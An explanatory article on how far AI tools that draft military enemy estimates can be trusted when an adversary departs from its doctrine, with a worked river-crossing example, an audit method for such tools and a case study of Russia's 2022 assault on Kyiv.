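# Reliability of AI-generated enemy estimates when the adversary does not follow its doctrine

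## What an enemy estimate is and what doctrine contributes to it

An enemy estimate is a judgement of what an enemy force can do and is likely to do, usually given as a ranked list of courses of action. Each course of action is a possible plan that sets out what the force would do, where, when and with which units. Intelligence officers build these estimates from maps, reports and their knowledge of the enemy's doctrine, which is an armed force's written account of how it intends to fight. Military staffs are now testing artificial intelligence (AI) tools that draft the estimate or rank the courses of action, including large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on large amounts of text. These tools also draw much of their information about the enemy from doctrine. This works as long as the enemy fights roughly as its doctrine describes, but armies often depart from doctrine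 because a commander chooses another plan or because they lack the troops, vehicles or fuel to follow it. The reliability of the estimate then depends on how much the enemy's actual behaviour differs from its doctrine.

### The four steps of intelligence preparation

American staffs produce the estimate through a procedure that the Army long called intelligence preparation of the battlefield. The U.S. Army manual *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlefield* (ATP 2-01.3, 2019) divides it into four steps. First, the staff define the operational environment by marking out the area in which the unit will operate and the wider area that can affect it, identifying the features that matter there, and listing what they do not yet know. Second, they describe the environment's effects on both sides, such as which slopes stop a tank and which roads refugees would fill. Third, they evaluate the enemy's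 equipment, strength, training and preferred way of fighting. Fourth, they determine the enemy's possible courses of action, which make up the ranked list.

The four steps are numbered, but staffs continue all of them throughout an operation and revise the products as reports come in. Where they lack information, they may make an assumption, provided the commander knows it is one.

An older U.S. Army field manual, FM 34-130, has the same four steps as ATP 2-01.3 in nearly the same words, and Australian planners use them too, according to an article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum. The current edition of ATP 2-01.3, Change 2 of January 2024, replaced "battlefield" with "operational environment" in the method's name. According to a bookseller's description, AbeBooks' *ATP 2-01.3 Intelligence Preparation of the Operational Environment*, the revision aligned the manual with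 two broader intelligence manuals, including the Army's FM 2-0. The Lightning Press' *Previous Editions (Limited Stock)*, a handbook publisher's catalogue page, describes the material it took from Change 2 as terminology changes, and DVIDS's *From Intelligence to Effects*, a military article on targeting, lists the same four steps under the new name. The method in the 2019 text, last amended before the renaming in January 2021, therefore appears to stand, though some of the wording may differ. More revision is likely because the Army is expanding the material on enemy drones in FM 2-0, according to the U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance’*.

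### One brigade, from template to indicator

Suppose an invented enemy unit, the 4th Mechanised Brigade, holds the east bank of a river, and a friendly division on the west bank wants to know what the brigade will do.

The analysts begin with a doctrinal template, a diagram of how the brigade would deploy and act by its doctrine before anyone considers terrain or circumstances. (The Army's term is "threat template"; the U.S. Marine Corps' *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlespace* (2023) uses "doctrinal template".) The Marine Corps manual has an example for a brigade in defence that can stand in for the 4th. It has three zones. In the disruption zone, at the front, small detachments ambush the approaching force and hit it with precise fire to slow it and push it onto bad ground. In the battle zone, behind that, mechanised companies hold positions behind an antitank ditch and minefields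 three or four rows deep. The support zone, at the rear, contains the logistics units and a company that can reach an airborne landing within 45 minutes. Such a template shows every unit two levels down, which for a brigade means its companies, and the distances between them. Notes beside the drawing give the brigade's preferred options if the defence fails, which are to withdraw or to block the ground with obstacles.

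This sheet does not refer to any actual river. A second sheet shows the brigade's attack. In the invented doctrine, an attacking brigade crosses water by pontoon bridge, and its bridging trucks move to within a few kilometres of the bank the night before.

In the fourth step the analysts lay these sheets over the map. Each becomes a situation template, which is the doctrinal template fitted to actual terrain, weather and forces to show one course of action. Marsh covers the northern third of the bank, so the brigade's three battalions cannot stand side by side and one of them goes into reserve. The brigade has lost a third of its tanks. Bridges could go in only two places, where the river has firm ground on both sides. The analysts produce three situation templates, in which the brigade defends the river line, attacks across it, or withdraws to a ridge 20 kilometres to the east. These templates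 still contain a good deal of doctrine. The U.S. Army says a situation template may include doctrinal rates of march, so the timings as well as the layout can come from the enemy's manual rather than from observation.

The analysts then compare the three templates. Artillery close to the river fits a defence and an attack equally well, so seeing it does little to show which is planned. Where the templates differ, the analysts mark a named area of interest, a place where activity would favour one course over another. That activity is called an indicator. The only hard ground where bridging trucks could wait is a quarry near the southern crossing, so bridging trucks there are an indicator of attack. Fresh mines along the firm stretches of bank point to defence, since a brigade that means to cross does not usually mine its own route. Headquarters and supply vehicles moving east point to withdrawal.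 The map with all the named areas on it is the event template, and a table called the event matrix lists what to look for in each area and when. The plan for collecting intelligence is based on these two products, so drones and patrols go to the quarry, the firm banks and the eastern road, and few go to the marsh.

### Most likely and most dangerous

The staff rank the courses from most to least likely, and separately mark the one that would do most harm to the friendly force. The same course can be both most likely and most dangerous. When time is short, the U.S. Army requires the staff to develop at least these two. The commander approves a plan optimised against the most likely course, with contingency options in case the enemy does something else. Which course is most dangerous depends on the friendly plan as much as on the enemy. An attack by the 4th Brigade is dangerous mainly because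 the division has stored its own fuel and bridges close to the west bank, and it would be less dangerous if they were 30 kilometres back. In the same passage, the Army concedes that it is "impossible to predict" which course the enemy will choose, and the article in The Cove cites this as an argument against the whole procedure.

An enemy course of action left off the list gets no template, indicators or contingency option, so the criteria for listing one matter. The Army gives two versions of them. One passage requires a valid enemy course to be, among other things, "consistent with threat doctrine or patterns of operation". A later passage requires it to be feasible, acceptable, suitable, distinguishable and complete, and does not include doctrine among the criteria.

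The manual's example fits the looser version. It comes from *The Defence of Duffer's Drift*, Ernest Swinton's training story about the Boer War. In the example, a Boer intelligence officer lists the ways a British platoon might hold a river crossing, including fighting from the riverbed. He notes that this option would break every rule of British doctrine, but keeps it on the list because it would be so dangerous to the Boers' mission. He ranks it as the least probable option, roughly as one would expect from an estimate that starts with doctrine.

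### Why staffs start from doctrine

Early on, analysts have little besides doctrine to start from. Staffs build their files on the enemy before the unit deploys, when nobody may have watched an enemy brigade fight but its manuals and organisation charts may have been available for years. Doctrine also describes what soldiers have practised. A battalion that has rehearsed one kind of river crossing will struggle to improvise another under fire, so it is more likely to use the written method than if that method existed only on paper. This inference is weaker if the training was poor. The Army considers an evaluation successful if its courses of action reflect what the enemy "is capable of and trained to do" in similar situations. Analysts also use doctrine to work out a unit's strength, by comparing the people and equipment it has with what it should have by doctrine.

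The Army and the Marine Corps both base templates on an enemy's training practices and observed patterns as well as its doctrine. Both also caution that most situations lack the ideal conditions the doctrine envisions, so the enemy's actual capabilities usually differ from those in the full set of templates.

Some enemies have little or no written doctrine, or none that anyone has obtained. For a new or little-known threat, the U.S. Army expects the staff to develop its own model during planning and to rely heavily on the work of higher headquarters and other agencies. Analysts then use records of past behaviour in place of doctrine. For example, there may be no template for a kidnapping cell, but analysts can study files on earlier kidnappings to find regularities in how long the preparations take, and from these judge likely places and participants. The Army also warns that ordinary military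 terms, such as "reconnaissance" or "end state", can bias the analysis of irregular groups, and that staffs may have to set them aside and work out new criteria for each group.

The U.S. Marine Corps has a generic model of an irregular enemy for use in training, but judges it "of limited value" for understanding such forces because it does not match the organisation of any real one. It advises studying irregular enemies wherever they operate. It also acknowledges that its knowledge of regular armies rests on how it understood them before 11 September 2001, and that they have evolved since. Manuals therefore offer an analyst or an AI tool little support in estimating what either kind of enemy will do.

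### Updating the estimate with Bayes' rule

An indicator should change the ranking, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. It multiplies the probability of each course before the observation by the chance of making that observation if that course were the true one, then scales the results to add up to one.

Suppose the staff put the chance of a defence at 60 per cent, an attack at 30 and a withdrawal at 10 (all the numbers here are invented). A drone then finds bridging trucks in the quarry. The staff would expect to see this eight times in ten if the brigade were going to attack, and one time in ten if it were going to defend or withdraw, since a brigade also moves trucks to deceive or to get them out of artillery range.

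| Course of action | Probability before | Chance of seeing the trucks | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Attack | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Withdraw | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The products add up to 0.31, and dividing each by 0.31 gives the last column, which sums to just under one because of rounding. This single observation raises the probability of an attack from 30 per cent to 77 per cent. Trucks in the quarry are eight times as probable under an attack as under a defence, so the odds between these two courses move by a factor of eight, from two to one against an attack to four to one in favour. An observation that was equally probable under every course would not change the probabilities.

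The arithmetic is valid for any numbers, so the estimate's reliability depends on where the numbers come from. The 0.80 is an unmeasured figure based on the brigade's doctrine, under which an attack over water needs a bridge and the trucks come up the night before. The table's three rows are the hypothesis set, the courses of action among which a staff or a tool divides all of its probability. Anything else the brigade might do therefore has a probability of zero.

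### What counts as a doctrine mismatch

Now suppose that the brigade does attack, but sends infantry through the marsh at night in small boats and brings up no bridges until it holds the far bank. This is a doctrine mismatch, a difference between the enemy behaviour the tool assumes and the adversary's actual behaviour. The tool's assumption may differ from the enemy's current manual. If the tool has learned from recent fighting that this brigade tends to cross in boats, the crossing departs from written doctrine but is not a mismatch. A brigade that follows a new manual exactly does create a mismatch for any tool that still relies on the old edition. The missing tanks are not a mismatch if the situation template has allowed for them.

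Bad sensor data and facts invented by an LLM can make an estimate just as wrong as a doctrine mismatch can. If an image classifier mistakes fuel trucks for bridging trucks, the tool may raise the probability of an attack even though its assumptions about how the brigade attacks are correct. An LLM may also invent a second bridging company that appears in none of the documents or reports it was given. In a pure doctrine mismatch, every report can be accurate and every quotation from the enemy's manual genuine, so the usual checks miss the problem. Another drone pass over the quarry would reveal the fuel trucks, and comparing the LLM's answer with the source documents would expose the invented company, but neither check would find the boats in the marsh.

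A wrong estimate matters because the division has already acted on it. Its reconnaissance is watching the quarry, its reserve is waiting behind the southern crossing, and its artillery has planned fires on the two firm stretches of bank. Once the boats land, the staff can correct the estimate in minutes, but the reserve may need hours to reach the marsh.

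## Finding out which doctrine the tool has learned

In the river example, the division watched the wrong stretch of bank because of one assumption, that an attack over water needs bridging trucks nearby the night before. To find assumptions like this before relying on a tool, a staff needs to know what material the tool's predictions of enemy behaviour are based on, who wrote it, how old it is, and what the tool falls back on when that material doesn't cover a situation. Some older planning systems store their assumptions as rules that anyone can read. A model trained on recorded exercises has no such rules, so an inspector has to examine the recordings. LLMs are harder to inspect because they combine the documents a staff supplies with what they learned in earlier training.

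### Rules written by hand

The Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET) is a well-documented example of a system with written rules. The Carnegie Group, a small American company, began work on it in 1996, according to *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (Ground, Kott and Budd, 2016). A planner enters a rough plan of 2 to 20 tasks, and CADET expands it into as many as 500 detailed actions in about 20 seconds.

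The enemy's behaviour enters CADET at two points. First, the planner types in what the enemy will probably do (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016, *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*). CADET then adds enemy reactions by a method called action-reaction-counteraction, which its designers took from the Army's manual wargaming procedure. Each time CADET adds an action to the plan, it checks its stored rules for an enemy reaction. If it finds one, it adds the reaction, which can trigger a friendly counteraction in the same way.

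*Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) illustrates this with a forward passage of lines, in which one friendly unit moves through the positions of another and then engages the enemy. Both units are vulnerable to artillery during the passage, so a rule makes CADET search for enemy artillery within range. If it finds a battery, it adds "artillery fire" to the plan as that battery's reaction, then generates the friendly response. It does not compare this reaction with others the enemy might choose. The plan will show a battery holding its fire to stay hidden only if somebody has written a rule for that or entered it by hand.

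An inspector can find all this by reading the rules, and the papers explain where the rules came from. CADET's task model was specific to the U.S. Army. For battle losses, the designers started from a published formula, found that its results differed from what users expected, and changed it to match the judgement of panels of serving and retired officers. They also required plans to stay within doctrinal rules that the user understood. These choices make CADET easy to inspect but unlikely to predict an enemy action that would surprise an American officer.

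The age of the rules is harder to establish. Because tactics change during operations, Kott and colleagues wanted users with no programming skills to be able to edit the rules in the field. Two neighbouring rules could therefore be years apart. Where CADET has no rule, it relies only on the planner's own entries. Kott and Ownby acknowledge that it does not reason about deception. A later American research programme, RAID, set out to address this.

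CADET did well in a test in which nine Army and Marine officers graded plans for five brigade-sized attacks without knowing which came from CADET and which from human staffs. On a ten-point scale, where 5 meant typical quality for the time, CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the human plans 4.4, an insignificant difference given a standard deviation of about 2. A plan took about 0.4 person-hours with CADET and 16 without it. The judges never felt that CADET neglected the enemy.

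These grades measure how good American officers thought the plans were. Nobody compared the enemy reactions in the plans with what a real enemy did, and a judge who shared CADET's assumption about the artillery would have had no reason to mark a plan down for it. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) has the same problem. It tested an AI-powered adversary in a wargame between NATO and Russia, and one of its criteria was whether experts would recognise the adversary's behaviour as realistic.

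### Models trained on exercises and simulations

In War Room (2026), the U.S. Army War College's online journal, Edward Ballanco proposes training an enemy-prediction tool on records from the National Training Center. At the center, in the Californian desert, visiting Army brigades fight a resident opposing force. The page is dated August 2026, but in the text, DeepMind's program for playing the computer game StarCraft II is still unfinished, and Ballanco is listed as a 2018 graduate. The proposal therefore dates from about 2018 and shows how people thought about the problem then.

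The Army had records of about 50 brigade visits, or rotations. The records included when vehicles moved, fired and took hits, and the effects of simulated artillery and aircraft. Ballanco conceded that 50 rotations might be too few to learn from, and suggested starting with the many company-sized fights in each one.

In these records, a U.S. Army unit plays the enemy. A model trained on them would learn where that unit usually puts its tanks and how many it will risk in an exercise where nobody dies. Some of these habits may come from a foreign army's doctrine and others from American soldiers who know the ground well, and the model could not tell them apart. The records also leave out soldiers on foot. When an infantry weapon hits a vehicle, the records show the hit but not where the shot came from. The model would therefore have almost no basis for predicting infantry in small boats, even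 if the opposing force had once tried something similar.

Ballanco's alternative was to have a model play a military simulation against itself millions of times. This needs far fewer records, but somebody has to decide what counts as success. Ballanco suggested rewarding the model for destroying opposing forces or seizing key terrain. An enemy trained on those rewards would always pursue them, whereas a real commander might prefer to save his brigade for a later battle. *Are You REDy?*, an article on simulation in defence planning, warns of predictable enemy forces that act according to the friendly side's assumptions. Training both sides on the same reward is one way to produce such forces.

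Ballanco wanted the tool to find both the enemy's best course of action and its most likely one, but self-play would help mostly with finding the best. Kott and Ownby point out that the two can differ greatly, because culture, doctrine and psychology affect what a commander chooses.

In the fictional scene that opens Ballanco's article, an intelligence officer sends the details of each engagement back to a shared database. Over time, these reports would add evidence about real enemies to the training data. Until then, the inspector of a tool trained on rotations needs their dates, the identity of the unit that played the enemy and a list of what the sensors missed. If the tool was trained through self-play, the inspector needs the simulation's rules and rewards.

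### Language models and the documents they use

Developers can teach an LLM doctrine by training it further on the text, which changes the model's numerical weights. They can also leave the weights unchanged and put the text in the prompt, either whole or as passages that a search program selects for each question. An inspector can read, date and delete a document in the prompt, but cannot remove a manual from the weights after the model has been trained on it.

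COA-GPT, an experimental planning tool from the U.S. Army's research laboratory, gets its doctrine from the prompt. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) reproduces the tool's instructions in full. The doctrine consists of three short passages that name the forms of manoeuvre, the four main offensive tasks and the three main defensive ones. None of it concerns a particular enemy. The model receives each enemy unit's type and exact map coordinates as data, and it may give commands only to friendly units.

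In the test, StarCraft II's built-in computer player controlled the enemy. Its ground units moved to fixed positions at three river crossings and fired at anything in range, while its aircraft flew a fixed patrol. The best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4 per cent below a human expert, but the test did not require it to predict what the enemy would do. Goecks and Waytowich list a more complex enemy as future work. If a staff asked this version for enemy courses of action, nearly all the enemy behaviour in the answer would come from the general training of GPT-4 Turbo, the OpenAI model it used.

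That description may no longer fit the tool. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes COA-GPT as part of a large Army experiment in July 2026, with a design that lets researchers easily swap components. An inspector would have to start again after each swap that affects the model or its documents.

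A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used LLMs more widely during an exercise in Louisiana in April 2026. Its commander, Colonel Richard Ryan Bell, said the brigade had trained them on "our doctrine", meaning Army, joint and divisional doctrine, along with the unit's own procedures and formats (transcript in Wright, 2026, *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*). All of this training material describes how the brigade's own side fights. It suits a tool that helps write orders, and the brigade could send out a warning order in under half an hour. The intelligence section's model also processed more than 25,000 drone reports in ten days, so it had plenty of information about where the enemy was.

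The brigade also used AI to red-team its courses of action, which means looking for weaknesses as an enemy would. To do that, a model needs some basis for predicting the enemy's responses, and Bell named no enemy manual. Unless the intelligence section had loaded one he did not mention, the predictions must have come from the reports, American doctrine and the models' general training. The exercise was a poor test of whether this mattered, because the opposing force, Geronimo, is also a U.S. Army unit.

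Bell did not let the models develop courses of action, because he thinks LLMs "don't really understand three-dimensional space". Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* takes its headline from this limit, which should also apply to enemy courses of action, since they have to fit the same terrain. How the doctrine got into the models is unclear. Bell said "trained", but DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026) says the brigade "fed" it in, which could mean the brigade only supplied documents.

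*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark of LLMs' military decisions, lists adversary analysis among the uses of Defense Llama, a model from the American company Scale AI. The model's training material included military doctrine, humanitarian law and policies in line with U.S. Defense Department guidelines, according to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025). A model trained on this material might predict that an enemy will observe American legal limits, even if that enemy has never accepted them.

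Some staffs do supply material about the enemy. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes a wargame at the Army's Command and General Staff College in which an LLM had American operations manuals and handbooks on both sides' capabilities. A capability handbook can give the range of a gun without showing when the enemy would fire it. When the staff described every friendly action in detail, the outcomes consistently favoured the friendly side, and a shorter prompt gave more realistic ones. These results give reason to doubt the article's claim that AI can play the enemy "without friendly bias". An inspector should therefore read the prompts as well as the documents supplied to the model.

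In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose a South Korean design in which enemy doctrine has a much larger role. They would train a model on enemy doctrine to produce the doctrinal template, then fit the template to the terrain and to reports of enemy units. The model would also estimate the positions of unobserved units. In their example, enemy doctrine puts command posts on high ground along the main line of attack and artillery behind hills, so the model looks for suitable hills. The resulting map shows observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines.

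Doctrine affects both the starting template and the missing pieces of this map, which then goes into a simulation that evaluates courses of action. An inspector should check whether the simulation treats the dashed units as less certain than the solid ones. Park and colleagues have not tested the design. Their references include American manuals, one from 1994, but no source for the enemy's doctrine. They also suggest using the same model for friendly and enemy courses of action, provided it has learned the enemy's doctrine.

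### Mirror-imaging

Mirror-imaging means assuming that the enemy reasons as we do. Analysts did this long before they had AI tools, and each kind of tool can reproduce it. With CADET, it could come from the officers who adjusted the loss formula. In self-play, it could come from a reward that both sides share. A model that plans for both sides, as in the South Korean design, could apply friendly forces' habits to the enemy wherever the enemy's doctrine leaves a gap.

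An LLM can do the same even when a staff has given it the right manual. It writes its answer a few characters or a word at a time, and the probability of each piece depends on the prompt and the patterns in its weights. Adding a manual to the prompt changes these probabilities but not the weights. If the manual clearly answers the question, the model will often follow it. If it doesn't answer the question, the model relies on its general training. When the manual conflicts with that training, the model may follow either.

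Suppose the enemy 4th Brigade's manual forbids the commander to commit his reserve without permission from division. American doctrine encourages junior commanders to act on their own initiative, and much military history in English praises those who did. An LLM asked what happens when the friendly division crosses the river might predict that the reserve will counterattack within the hour, when it would actually still be waiting for permission. The LLM could make this mistake even while citing the correct page of the enemy manual for the reserve's size and position.

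General training can also improve the estimate. The training data may include news reports of how this army has fought since the manual came out, in which case a prediction that contradicts the manual could be closer to the truth. A reader cannot tell from the answer alone whether the model used such evidence or simply attributed American habits to the enemy.

### The audit

To audit the tool, the inspector first lists everything that could shape its predictions about the enemy, including manuals, hand-written rules, exercise records, loss tables, example plans, the prompt, and the underlying LLM with its training cutoff date. For each item, the inspector records who wrote it, whose behaviour it describes and how old its contents are. If nothing on the list describes this enemy's behaviour, the tool's predictions come from general training or another army's habits, and the staff should know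 that before going further.

File dates are a poor guide to the age of the contents. A program that collected the War Room article would probably date it 2026, though its contents are about eight years older. The CADET papers are dated 2015 and 2016, but one of them places a programme that began in 2004 in the near future. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) puts the interval between major updates to doctrine manuals at five to seven years, so even a current edition may describe a force as it was several years ago.

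Next, the inspector changes one doctrinal rule that matters to the estimate, such as the one about bridging trucks, and asks for the estimate again. Under the original rule, a sighting of the trucks in the quarry raised the probability of an attack from 30 to 77 per cent. Suppose the inspector edits the manual so that the trucks stay 30 kilometres back until infantry hold the far bank. Trucks in the quarry would then no longer indicate an attack, and the probability should stay at 30 per cent.

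The tool's new answer shows how much weight it still gives to the trucks. If *p* is the probability of an attack after the sighting, that weight is the odds after the sighting divided by the odds before it:

weight = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] ÷ [0.30 / 0.70]

| Tool's probability of attack with the edited manual | Weight given to the trucks | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 1 | The tool follows the edited rule |
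| 55 per cent | About 2.9 | The edited rule competes with another source |
| 77 per cent | 8 | The tool ignores the edit and uses another source |

The other source could be a second document that repeats the old rule, so the inspector should search the list for one before attributing the assumption to general training. The inspector can also delete the rule altogether. If the trucks still have a weight of eight when no document contains a bridging rule, the assumption almost certainly comes from general training.

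LLMs can give different answers to the same question. Goecks and Waytowich attribute the variation in their results to the different plans that COA-GPT generated, since the game was mostly predictable. The inspector should therefore run the tool perhaps 20 times with each version of the manual and compare the averages.

The staff-college wargame included a similar check. The LLM had estimated that a friendly battalion would keep 75 per cent of its combat power while attacking a larger force, which the staff thought too optimistic. They reran the turn, and the figure fell to 65 per cent with weak artillery, 70 with weak air support and 55 with both. The model was evidently using those inputs, although this did not show that any of the four figures was right. The staff varied only friendly support, but an audit would vary an enemy rule in the same way.

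The method depends on the tool. In CADET, an inspector could delete the artillery rule and see whether the enemy battery still fired on the passage of lines. In the South Korean design, if the developers edited the rule that puts artillery behind hills and retrained the model, the dashed batteries should move. A model trained on exercises would need retraining without some of the rotations, which is slow and may be expensive. If an LLM has doctrine in its weights, the inspector can put an edited rule in the prompt, but this tests only whether the prompt can override the training.

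Finally, the inspector asks for the same estimate with the enemy's name changed throughout the documents and reports, but with the same terrain, equipment and doctrine. An invented name is a good first choice, followed by the name of another real army. If the probability of an attack falls from 77 to 50 per cent when the real country's name is removed, the name was affecting the estimate through something outside the supplied documents. That could be useful knowledge of how the country fights or a stereotype about it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* examines LLMs' military decisions for regional bias, among other faults. In either case, the estimate relied on an undated source that was not on the staff's list.

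An estimate that stays the same under every name is reassuring only if it changed when the inspector altered the bridging rule. If neither edit changes the estimate, the tool may be giving much the same answer regardless of the brigade or river.

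## Measuring how far the adversary departs from its doctrine

An audit can show that a tool relies on the bridging rule, but not whether the 4th Brigade follows it. To find out, analysts compare the doctrine with what the force has done in the field and count how often the two agree. They also need to record the reason for each departure. A brigade that has lost its bridging trucks may return to the written method when new ones arrive, but a commander who prefers boats will probably use them again.

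### Why armies depart from their doctrine

Some forces cannot do what their doctrine requires. Russian troops performed well in Crimea and Syria, but those operations were limited and had achievable objectives, according to *Training in the Russian Armed Forces* (2023) from CNA, an American research centre. The 2022 invasion of Ukraine needed far more coordination between services and exposed training problems that the smaller operations had not. *The Intellectual Failures Behind Russia’s Bungled Invasion*, from the British defence institute RUSI, also identifies weaknesses in basic skills such as logistical planning. For an enemy like this, analysts should keep the doctrinal plan in the template but assume worse performance, such as slower marches and fewer working guns. They also need evidence from tasks as hard as the one they expect, because Russia's record in Crimea and Syria alone would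 not have revealed its training problems.

Other commanders could follow doctrine but choose a different plan. Slower march rates in the template won't account for that, so analysts have to add the other plan to their set of hypotheses and learn more about the people who decide. In *Strange Debacle*, Dougherty (2022) describes a similar gap in knowledge from his time in the Pentagon. CIA analysts studied national leaders and military analysts studied commanders, but few people could combine the two in a wargame. Organisers often relied instead on experts in the enemy's forces and doctrine, which causes trouble if the enemy's leaders ignore that doctrine.

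An army may also change its methods during a war. Ifri, a French research institute, argues in *Russia's War in Ukraine* (2022) that within six months the Russian army fell back on an old pattern of positional warfare with heavy artillery. Dougherty had noticed a change by June 2022 but saw it as a move towards doctrine, because Russia was now pursuing limited objectives with massed firepower. Adaptation can therefore bring an army closer to its manuals, and analysts should date every observation and give recent ones more weight. In a September 2026 study, Ifri judges that Russia's air power guidelines have proved outdated and even self-defeating since the war began.

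Deception needs another correction. Geroux recalls in *Russian Urban Operations Doctrine and the Attacks on Kyiv and Kharkiv* that, before the 2022 invasion, some observers thought the Russian units in Belarus were a demonstration meant only to hold Ukrainian troops near Kyiv while the real attack went into the Donbas. Those units then attacked Kyiv. An analyst who suspects deception should keep every course of action on the list and give less weight to signs that the enemy can easily fake. The 4th Brigade can park a few bridging trucks in the quarry for show, but moving all its ammunition forward would take much more effort. An enemy known for following its manuals has more to gain from this kind of deception.

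Sometimes an enemy appears to depart from its doctrine only because outsiders have misread that doctrine or hold an old copy. Before the invasion of Ukraine, many commentators expected a Russian "shock and awe" air campaign. The historian Hew Strachan, in a foreword reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), points out that this was American doctrine, as seen in Iraq in 2003. According to Renz (2023), in *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine*, specialists also objected for years that the idea of "hybrid warfare", the supposed Russian mixture of disinformation, proxies and force, did not come from Russian military thinking. In such cases, analysts need to correct their own understanding of the doctrine, and more surveillance of the enemy would not help much.

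### The assault on Kyiv

On 24 February 2022 Russian columns entered Ukraine from several directions, and helicopters landed 200 to 300 airborne soldiers at Hostomel airport, about 20 kilometres north-west of Kyiv. Dozens of transport aircraft were reportedly on their way with at least 1,000 more. Geroux thinks the aircraft turned back because of the fighting and Ukrainian shelling of the runway. Ground columns reached the edge of the capital within about two days, but Ukrainian troops stopped them there, and the Russians eventually withdrew.

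Russian doctrine has commanders and staffs at every level, from the whole theatre down to the tactical unit, calculate the "correlation of forces and means", a comparison of both sides' combat power, to work out where they can expect superiority. Estimates of the invasion force ran from 150,000 to 175,000 troops, against roughly 250,000 Ukrainians, and Strachan considers even the higher figure far too small for a front of about 1,000 kilometres. It is hard to see how a sound calculation could have produced this plan, but that is only indirect evidence of a departure from doctrine. The staffs may have done the calculation with bad inputs, since the Kremlin reportedly expected almost no resistance.

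Critics often add that Russia lacked the 3:1 superiority an attacker needs. Geroux says the ratio should have been higher in cities, between 6:1 and 15:1. He takes those figures from Canadian, British and American manuals, so a Russian force that fell short of them had not necessarily broken its own doctrine. Strachan calls the 3:1 rule "profoundly misleading" and says its origins are unclear. The shortfall may help explain why the assault failed, but it should not count as a departure from doctrine unless the ratio appears in a Russian manual.

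The air campaign departed from doctrine much more clearly. Russian theorists have written a great deal about the "initial period of war", the opening days or months in which each side tries to gain a decisive advantage. *An Assessment of the Initial Period of War* (McDermott and Bartles, 2022) describes the method as coordinated air and missile strikes, combined with electronic and cyber attacks, to destroy the enemy's air defences and command. Russia had 1,857 combat aircraft on paper to Ukraine's 160, but on the first day observers mostly saw Russian aircraft flying alone or in pairs. McDermott and Bartles found no sign of an attempt to suppress Ukraine's air defences, and the aircraft did not fly that night.

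The record on massed fires is more mixed. Under Russian doctrine, artillery and other long-range weapons should prepare the way before ground troops attack. Around Kyiv the Russians did not mass enough fire to break through. After heavy losses among officers, battalions also struggled to call for artillery and had to wait for higher headquarters to arrange it. Dougherty lists the poor use of artillery among Russia's unforced errors. But Kharkiv was under constant rocket and artillery fire by the third day.

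Russian ground troops were supposed to fight in battalion tactical groups, units of about 800 people that combine infantry, armour, artillery and air defence. They seem not to have done so in their worst engagements. McDermott and Bartles describe columns of only tanks or only motorised infantry, strung out along roads and well ahead of their supplies. Russia also needed conscripts and reservists for a long, large-scale war, but it began without mobilising them. Kofman and Lee (2022), in *Not Built for Purpose*, treat manpower and force structure as a critical and neglected influence on the war.

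Urban operations are the hardest item to score. In the Soviet and Russian doctrinal method called "from the march", columns drive straight into a city centre, bypass defenders and seize the government buildings before anyone can organise a defence. Geroux argues that the Russians used this method in Kyiv and Kharkiv but misapplied it. The columns were meant to be fast, but in Bucha, outside Kyiv, they moved slowly in single file, and in Kharkiv soldiers walked beside and behind light vehicles when they should have been well ahead. Ukrainian troops ambushed and destroyed the columns.

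The score also depends on which version of the doctrine is used. In the Soviet sequence, the attackers surround the city before sending columns in. In the later Russian sequence, they first seize a suburb and drive for the centre, and surround the whole city only if that fails. Entering Kyiv without surrounding it therefore departed from the older version but was consistent with the newer one. When the columns failed, the Russians tried to surround the city, as the newer sequence requires, but lacked the troops to finish.

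An analyst who knew this doctrine could have predicted the rush for the capital, but it would have been a poor guide to how slowly and badly the columns would move.

### The dispute over the pre-war analysis

In *The Russia-Ukraine War*, Cohen and O'Brien accuse Western experts of grossly overestimating the Russian army and of being far too certain about it. They reject the excuse that the analysts made "the right mistake", meaning that the general staff had a good plan that President Putin spoiled. In their view, poor logistics would have hampered any plan, and armoured columns would still have been exposed to ambush. They found no evidence that the general staff had objected to attacking in so many directions at once.

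Dougherty defends the analysts, who assumed that Russian operations would follow Russian doctrine. The operations mostly did not. He argues that no credible analyst would have predicted that Russia would abandon its battalion groups and send small, unsupported units into ambushes. He also says that specialists had known about the problems with logistics and command for years, but wrongly assumed that Moscow knew about them too and would plan something modest enough to succeed.

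McDermott and Bartles trace the break with doctrine to Russia's leaders, who classed the invasion as a "special military operation". In Russian theory such an operation falls below the level of war, so the planners probably never applied the methods for the initial period of a war. This would explain the weak air campaign. The explanation would have been little use to a forecaster on 23 February, however, because the term had no agreed definition. A retired Russian colonel published one of the first attempts to define it on 28 March. Accepting this kind of explanation too easily is also risky, because analysts who can decide after each battle that the doctrine did not apply will never record a departure from it.

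Declaring a war probably would not have made the opening predictable anyway. In the first part of their study, McDermott and Bartles say that Russian planning for the initial period has "no templates" and that the methods vary from one conflict to the next. They add that Russian forces have usually underperformed in this period. A staff that expected the opening to follow doctrine would also have been wrong about several earlier wars.

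Renz disputes Cohen and O'Brien's account of what the analysts had said. She found mixed forecasts, and none of the individual specialists she reviewed had confidently predicted victory within days or weeks. Renz studies the Russian military herself, so she is defending her own field, but anyone can check her claim by collecting and counting the forecasts. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, made a different mistake, which was more about Moscow's judgement than about its army. Until January 2022 it thought a full invasion unlikely because it would do Russia too much harm.

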